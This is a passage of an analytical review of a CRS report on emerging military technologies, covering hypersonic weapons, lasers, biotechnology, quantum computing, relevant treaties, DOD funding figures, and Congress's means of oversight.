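"Fielded" does not necessarily mean proven. *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, from DOD's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes Dark Eagle as a prototype. The Army planned to assess it under operational conditions between July and September 2026, and the results will be classified. In CRS's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), a former DOD official says the department was building prototypes and had not yet decided to acquire hypersonic weapons.

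CRS counted Avangard as fielded when Russia announced two missiles. A Dark Eagle battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles, so by the same standard the United States has now fielded a hypersonic weapon. The country still has only one battery, though Lozano expects the next two to be ready faster, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

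Sayler's technical reason for the American delay is that U.S. weapons must be more accurate, because Russia and China can put nuclear warheads on theirs and the United States is not known to plan that. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead releases 200,000 times as much energy as half a ton of TNT, so by a rough calculation it can miss by nearly sixty times as far and do the same damage. An American glider has to hit precisely after its surface has reached temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. That explains some of the difficulty, but the two early failures were more basic. In the first, the glider never separated from its rocket.

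### Do hypersonic weapons make war more likely?

Some analysts play down the danger of hypersonic weapons because Russia and China already have ICBMs. Their argument is persuasive for a nuclear attack on American cities. CRS notes that the United States relies on nuclear deterrence, not missile defense, against Russia's long-range missiles. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle can evade US missile defenses, but those defenses were never meant to stop a Russian attack.

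The argument is weaker for a regional war. A DF-17 aimed at an American base in the Pacific could destroy aircraft or radars within minutes, without a nuclear warhead, and ICBMs are no substitute for that. The argument also doesn't address China's and Russia's concerns. Sayler explains that they fear American hypersonic weapons could destroy many of their nuclear missiles in a first strike and that US missile defenses could then stop the rest. Dark Eagle will probably make that fear worse, even though it carries no nuclear warhead.

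### Directed energy weapons

A laser weapon heats a spot on its target until something burns through or breaks. According to 2020 DOD briefings that Sayler cites, a laser of about 100 kilowatts (kW) could stop drones, rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. One of about 300 kW could also stop small boats and cruise missiles that fly across the beam, and one of 1 megawatt (1,000 kW) might stop ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons. Sayler notes that experts disagree on the exact figures and that weather and countermeasures matter.

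Distance is one reason the power a laser needs rises so quickly. Even a perfect beam spreads to a width of about 2.44λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the focusing mirror. With a wavelength of one micrometer and a 30-centimeter mirror, the spot is about 4 centimeters wide at 5 kilometers. At 10 kilometers it is twice as wide and covers four times the area, so the laser needs four times the power to heat the target at the same rate.

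In 2022, DOD told CRS that lasers of about 150 kW were feasible. DOD planned to reach 500 kW by fiscal year 2025 and 1 megawatt by fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. It is unclear whether DOD met either target. Lockheed Martin delivered a 300 kW laser to DOD in September 2022 and won a contract in 2023 to build a 500 kW laser.

A powerful laboratory laser also has to fit on a ship or truck, along with its power supply and cooling, before it is a weapon. The American systems that Sayler lists are much weaker: a 30 kW laser that the Navy put on the USS *Ponce* in 2014, a 60 kW laser on the destroyer *Preble*, and 50 kW lasers that an Army unit received in 2023. The *Ponce* laser could reportedly shoot down drones, so 100 kW can't be a strict minimum for shooting down small drones.

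High-powered microwave weapons work differently. They disable electronics, which makes them a possible defense against drones and roadside bombs.

Sayler gives the power of only one Chinese laser, the 30 kW truck-mounted LW-30, citing a 2018 report from an air show. She also quotes a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would probably field a ground-based laser against satellite sensors by 2020, but doesn't say whether it did. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with some of its mobile ICBM units. Analysts think Russia means to use it to dazzle satellites, but its power is not publicly known. This evidence shows that both countries have laser programs, but it isn't enough to rank them against the United States.

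### Biotechnology

The gene-editing tool CRISPR uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or add new DNA. US agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that such tools could enhance or degrade soldiers' performance. They also warned that synthetic biology, which can create genetic code not found in nature, might let more groups make biological weapons. The unclassified US programs that Sayler describes deal mainly with medicine and making materials.

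The report's evidence on Chinese biotechnology is mostly civilian. In 2016 Chinese scientists were the first to use CRISPR on people, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. The report says he acted "perhaps with the approval of the Chinese government," but it gives no evidence of approval, and a footnote notes that China sent him to prison for three years.

She also writes that China's national gene bank, which holds some American genetic data, could help it develop "precision bioweapons." This is speculation. Human populations differ mainly in how common particular gene variants are, so a weapon that harmed one group and spared others would be very hard to make.

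China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give its armed forces access to civilian research. A 2019 article by Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick reported that China's top military body had funded work on brain science and human performance enhancement, and that military hospitals were studying CRISPR. This work shows interest, but it does not establish that China has a usable capability. Sayler acknowledges that public information on military applications is limited.

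Official concern about the industry as a whole has grown since she wrote. In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned that China was pulling ahead and that the United States had about three years to respond.

Sayler says Russian biotechnology lags behind that of the United States and China, but suspects that Russia would show little restraint in using it. She points to the Novichok nerve agent attack on a former double agent in Britain, and to the secret biological weapons program the Soviet Union ran in violation of its treaty commitments. Novichok is a chemical weapon, so the attack is evidence of Russia's willingness to break rules but not much evidence of its abilities in biotechnology. She also cites a US export control committee, which found "reasonable cause" in 2020 to link three Russian institutes to a biological weapons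 program. She could have cited the State Department's stronger statement, made since 2021, that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program.

### Quantum technology

Quantum sensors measure tiny changes in motion, gravity or magnetic fields. In 2019 the Defense Science Board considered them ready for military missions such as navigation without GPS. Sayler also repeats the idea that they might make the oceans "transparent" and expose submarines that carry nuclear missiles. This is difficult because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away requires a sensor a thousand times more sensitive. The sea also has its own magnetic noise.

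Sayler has good reason to call China a world leader in quantum communications. China launched the first quantum satellite in 2016 and built a 2,000-kilometer quantum network between Beijing and Shanghai. These systems distribute encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping, although she notes that a spy can still intercept messages at the relay stations. The US National Security Agency does not recommend the method for national security systems, so part of China's lead is in a technology the American government has chosen not to rely on.

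Quantum computers threaten common encryption because they could factor very large numbers. For example, one way to factor 15 is to divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and look at the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. An ordinary computer can't find the length of the pattern for a number hundreds of digits long in any practical time, but a large quantum computer could.

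Sayler writes that breaking current encryption would take around 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and that the most advanced machines have around 256. The figure of 256 comes from a 2021 article and was already wrong in February 2024, since IBM had announced a chip with 1,121 qubits two months earlier. The figure of 20 million matches a 2019 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå for factoring a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney cut that estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better qubits.

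Most of those qubits would be needed to correct errors, so raw counts are a poor measure of how close anyone is to breaking codes. Still, the estimated number of qubits needed has fallen twentyfold in six years, which makes the 2018 forecast she cites of a code-breaking prototype between 2030 and 2040 look less cautious than it did. An opponent can also store encrypted messages now and read them later. The United States published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024, and the National Security Agency wants national security systems to finish switching by 2035.

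Russia, according to a 2019 article in *Nature* that she cites, was probably five to ten years behind in quantum computing.

### Which treaties apply?

No treaty deals specifically with hypersonic weapons. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that did not cover China, limited ICBMs, and Russia agreed that those carrying Avangard counted. Sayler noted that the treaty was due to expire in 2026, but her discussion leaves out Putin's suspension of Russia's participation in February 2023. New START was the only treaty that limited the missiles carrying Avangard, and it ended on 5 February 2026.

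The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and some analysts think a nuclear-armed glide vehicle would violate it if launched the way China launched its test vehicle in 2021. But in 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said a similar Soviet system did not violate the treaty because it would not complete a full orbit.

The main rule on lasers is a 1995 protocol that bans the use of weapons designed to blind people permanently. It is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, though Sayler calls it Protocol I, which bans weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. As she explains, the ban does not cover developing or owning such lasers, or blindness that a laser causes incidentally. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people remain legal, as do those that damage satellites' sensors.

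The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The United States, China and Russia have all ratified it. Its members review it every five years, but it has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons program. It also leaves countries free to use biotechnology to enhance their own soldiers.

No comparable treaty covers quantum technology. Governments have used export controls instead. In September 2024, the United States restricted sales of advanced quantum computers and the parts needed to build them.

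## What do the funding figures show, and what is Congress asked to consider?

Of the three militaries, Sayler can track spending by technology only for the U.S. military, because DOD has to ask Congress for money in public. Her figures still have gaps. The table lists the totals by fiscal year (FY) from the February 2024 report and earlier versions. Nearly all are budget requests, the amounts the administration asked Congress to provide.

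| Technology | February 2024 report | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Just over $600 million (FY2016), about $1.8 billion (FY2024) | $927 million (FY2020), $874 million (FY2022), $1.1 billion (FY2023) |
| Hypersonic weapons | $4.7 billion (FY2023), no separate FY2024 figure | About $3.0 billion (FY2021), $3.8 billion (FY2022) |
| Hypersonic defense | $225.5 million (FY2023) | $206.8 million (FY2021), $248 million (FY2022) |
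| Directed energy | About $1 billion (FY2024) | $235 million (FY2020), at least $1.04 billion (FY2023) |
| Biotechnology | $1.3 billion (FY2023), no FY2024 total | No total in July 2020 |
| Quantum technology | No DOD total | |

Sayler gives no total for LAWS either. In the first version, she noted a $1.7 billion request for autonomy in FY2021, but autonomy covers much more than weapons.

### How fast has AI funding grown?

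AI funding tripled from FY2016 to FY2024, growing at a compound rate of about 15% a year. Consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over the same period, so growth after inflation was closer to 11% a year.

The growth was uneven. In October 2021, Sayler replaced the FY2020 figure of $927 million with an FY2022 figure of $874 million, a drop of 6%. The figure then rose to $1.1 billion in November 2022 and $1.8 billion in February 2024. About three-quarters of the eight-year increase came in the last two years.

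Some of that jump may come from differences in accounting. Sayler took the FY2023 and FY2024 figures from different DOD budget documents, and she doesn't say whether both cover the same programs. This matters for AI because officials have to decide what counts as AI spending. If the Army adds image recognition to a drone, officials could count the cost of the software, the whole drone or neither.

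Sayler writes that DOD's "investments" in AI have grown to $1.8 billion. This latest figure is a request for unclassified programs, as she has explained in a footnote since November 2022, though "investments" sounds like money already spent. She adds that actual investment may be higher and, based on past years, is unlikely to be lower.

She also writes that DOD has more than 685 active AI projects. The April 2022 version has the same number, but the funding figure has doubled since then, so dividing $1.8 billion by 685 would not give the average cost of a project.

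### Why the figures can't be added up

The latest figures in the table add up to about $9 billion, but DOD did not request that sum in any single year, because the hypersonic and biotechnology figures are for FY2023 and the others are for FY2024. The AI total leaves out classified programs. The categories also overlap, since software that finds targets for a hypersonic missile could count as AI or as part of the missile.

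Congress can also provide more or less than DOD requests. For example, it added $300 million for a network of biomanufacturing plants, an amount equal to nearly a quarter of the FY2023 biotechnology request.

Much of the fourfold rise in reported directed energy funding between FY2020 and FY2023 may come from counting more programs. Sayler took the FY2020 figure of $235 million from DOD's budget overview. For FY2023, the Congressional Research Service did its own count across DOD and the military services and found at least $699 million for research and testing and $345 million for buying weapons. The FY2024 figure, which was roughly the same as the FY2023 total, came from a conversation with Frank Peterkin, the DOD official in charge of directed energy.

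DOD's funding requests for hypersonic weapons grew by more than half between FY2021 and FY2023, while its requests for defense against them barely changed. For every dollar it requested for defense, DOD requested about $14 for the weapons in FY2021 and about $21 in FY2023. For FY2024, DOD declined to give CRS a separate hypersonic figure and provided only an $11 billion total for "long-range fires," which includes other missiles. Comparing that total with the $4.7 billion requested for FY2023 would wrongly suggest that hypersonic funding more than doubled.

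CRS's 2025 paper on hypersonic weapons gives later figures, with requests of $6.9 billion for FY2025 and $3.9 billion for FY2026, a cut of more than 40%. In FY2026, DOD gave autonomy its own section of the budget for the first time and requested $13.4 billion for it. Most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it isn't comparable with the $1.8 billion for AI.

The total for all military research is much larger. DOD requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing in FY2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). More than $20 billion of that was for science and technology, the early work from which new weapons come. More than $37 billion of the total came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a law separate from the regular defense budget, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

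### Who decides how to spend the money?

The first concern in Sayler's chapter on common problems is unstable funding. In 2018, a government task force warned that swings in funding make it hard for suppliers to keep skilled workers and can drive some suppliers out of business. Other analysts reply that the swings often reflect unavoidable choices, or real doubts about whether a technology works. They have a point, since steady funding would also protect bad programs. DOD has spent billions of dollars on directed energy programs that it later canceled.

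Some analysts want more funding for research in general. The technology expert Martijn Rasser warns against cutting that funding to pay for a few "big bets," because "we just don't know where the next breakthroughs will come from." Others want DOD to adopt a technology strategy that would outlast individual leaders.

Management is also divided, with a different director and roadmap for each technology. Until May 2022, the directors reported to one official below the under secretary for research and engineering. DOD then put AI, hypersonics and directed energy under one deputy, and biotechnology and quantum technology under another. Sayler suggests that Congress look at how this affects efforts to combine technologies. AI and quantum computing, which she gives as an example of a promising combination, now fall under different deputies.

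A bigger problem, which GAO identified in February 2026, is that the under secretary's office sets priorities for all of DOD but has limited influence over the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The office had not told the services how much to invest in each critical technology. The Air Force's science and technology strategy dated from 2019, four years before the DOD-wide strategy it was supposed to support.

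The office had also issued no guidance on what the roadmaps should contain or who should help write them. GAO reviewed the roadmaps for all fourteen technology areas that DOD then considered critical, and found that they varied in how fully they covered the workforce, facilities and suppliers. GAO's test was lenient, because a roadmap got credit for "detailed" information on a topic if it mentioned three items from GAO's list.

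GAO recommended that DOD write the missing guidance and bring the services' strategies into line, and DOD agreed. GAO also suggested that Congress consider letting the under secretary certify the services' budgets, which means formally judging whether they match DOD's priorities. This would partly reverse the FY2020 NDAA, in which Congress removed the office's authority to supervise how DOD allocates research money. Emil Michael's shorter list of six priorities clarifies what he wants the services to fund, but doesn't give him the power to certify their budgets.

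### Hiring and buying

Sayler cites reports that DOD struggles to hire technical experts because companies offer higher salaries and more money for research. Others say that many technology workers think they can change things faster outside government. Proposed remedies include more technical education at military academies and faster promotion for technology workers. Sayler gives the Defense Digital Service, which brought in people from industry for a year or two, as an example of progress, but Politico later reported, in April 2025, that nearly all of its staff were resigning.

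On acquisition, the process by which DOD buys things, the report cites a 2017 internal study that found information technology programs took an average of 81 months, nearly seven years, to become usable. By comparison, companies typically deliver a first version of their software in six to nine months.

The comparison is not quite fair, because DOD's figure covers the time from when officials begin weighing the alternatives until a military unit can use the system, while the companies' figure ends at a first version, which they then keep improving. Still, DOD can move much faster. It set up Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze images, in April 2017, and the team was fielding a prototype in combat by December. Critics say the hard part is doing this across the whole department.

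Sayler also reports that all twelve companies in a 2017 GAO study blamed the complexity of defense acquisition for their decision not to work with DOD. GAO had picked companies that already avoided DOD, so its finding helps explain why they stayed away but doesn't show how many others do the same. The four AI companies that took DOD contracts in July 2025 did so under prototype agreements, which bypass many of the usual rules. This suggests that the rules do affect whether companies work with DOD.

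Intellectual property is another obstacle. An official told GAO that it is the "life blood" of technology companies, and that DOD was pressing them for unlimited rights to their data and software. DOD issued a policy in 2019 to manage the problem and created a team of specialists to advise its buyers.

### Supply chains and theft

Sayler cites a study by the data company Govini which found that China might sabotage American hypersonic programs by supplying unreliable parts through small subcontractors. She also notes that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, warned in 2020 that the United States lacked the factories to make the chips AI needs. Congress authorized subsidies for chip factories in the FY2021 NDAA and funded them in 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, though the United States still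 depends heavily on Taiwan.

The report's figure for theft is more doubtful. Sayler writes that American industry loses more than $600 billion a year to theft and expropriation, citing a 2018 DOD memorandum. That is over three times DOD's research request for FY2026. In 2017, a private commission on intellectual property put the annual cost at between $225 billion and $600 billion, including counterfeit goods and pirated software. DOD seems to have turned the top of that range into a minimum. The number also covers the whole economy, so it is little help in estimating how much military technology other countries steal.

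The government's main defenses are reviews of foreign investment, which Congress extended to emerging technologies in 2018, and a DOD task force that helps companies and universities protect sensitive information. Some analysts want to include allies in these efforts, because a spy can steal a shared design from whichever country protects it least.

### What would it take to answer the questions?

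Sayler's technology chapters contain twenty questions for Congress, if each bullet point counts as one. Most of them need information that isn't public.

Sayler asks, "Are hypersonic weapons the most cost-effective means of executing these potential missions?" To answer that, Congress would first have to know what the missions are, which Sayler points out DOD had not defined, and then compare the alternatives. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in January 2023 that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with maneuverable warheads.

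If every missile that gets past the enemy's defenses destroys its target, the cost per target is the price of a missile divided by its chance of getting through. A hypersonic missile costs a third more than a ballistic missile, so it is the better buy only if the ballistic missile gets through less than three-quarters as often. If ballistic missiles got through 80% of the time, even a hypersonic missile that always got through would cost more per target. Which missile is the better buy therefore depends on how good Chinese and Russian defenses are, and the best estimates of that are secret.

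On directed energy, Sayler asks, "Does the technological maturity of DE weapons warrant current funding levels?" To answer that, Congress would need test results, such as how often a laser stops a drone in fog or dust and how often it breaks down, as well as the full cost of a shot. In the first version, she cited estimates of $1 to $20 per shot, but these covered only the electricity. If a laser cost $50 million and fired 10,000 useful shots before it wore out, each shot would cost $5,000 before electricity. That could still be much cheaper than a missile, but if the laser wore out after 100 shots, each would cost $500,000.

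"Emerging Military Technologies" also asks whether DOD's measures are "sufficient" to make the department follow its ethical principles for AI. To find out, Congress would need a list of DOD's AI systems, the result of each review, and a record of any systems that DOD fixed or stopped using.

### What DOD has to report

Congress has ordered DOD to provide some of this information. Section 1544 of the FY2024 NDAA, which bars the use of AI that violates DOD's ethical framework, also requires DOD to assess its AI and report any violations. DOD checks its own work, however, so Congress would need GAO or another outside body to verify the results.

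Section 251 of the same law gives the secretary of defense 30 days to tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain the reasons. The secretary doesn't need Congress's approval before making the change.

Section 218 calls for an annual report on hypersonic funding. Congress passed it in December 2023, while CRS was corresponding with DOD about the missing FY2024 figure. The report should let the defense committees follow the funding even when DOD gives CRS no breakdown.

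The most ambitious requirement is older. In section 247 of the FY2019 NDAA, Congress called for classified reports comparing the United States with its adversaries in AI, hypersonics, directed energy and quantum technology. Each has to cover spending, research, test facilities and staff, technical progress, deployment dates, and the adversaries' willingness to use the technology. Sayler can't make such a detailed comparison from public sources. Members of the defense committees may therefore know much more than her report tells them, but the public can't check one against the other. (Section 247 of the FY2022 NDAA is unrelated. It covers DOD's plans for carrying out the AI commission's recommendations.)

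Congress went further on AI in the FY2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. It told DOD to set up a team to assess AI models across the department and to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. It also ordered a steering committee to study the path to artificial general intelligence and how DOD should prepare for it. Sayler had written in the February 2024 report that such AI may never exist.

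### Who can check DOD's technical claims?

DOD reports are of limited use if nobody in Congress can tell whether their technical claims are right. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to help it judge such claims. In 1984, for example, the office published a study of space-based lasers and other directed energy weapons, which the Reagan administration hoped to use against Soviet missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, wrote the study and concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to be a basis for national policy.

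Sayler asks how mature directed energy weapons are but leaves the question open. Answering it would take the kind of study that the Office of Technology Assessment used to do for Congress. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 to help shrink the government, although it cost only about $20 million a year.

Opponents of reviving it argue that other bodies can do the work, including GAO, which set up a science and technology team in 2019. That team publishes technology assessments, but much of GAO's defense work is about management. In its February 2026 review, for example, GAO checked whether DOD's roadmaps covered workers, facilities and suppliers, but not whether the technologies in them would work.
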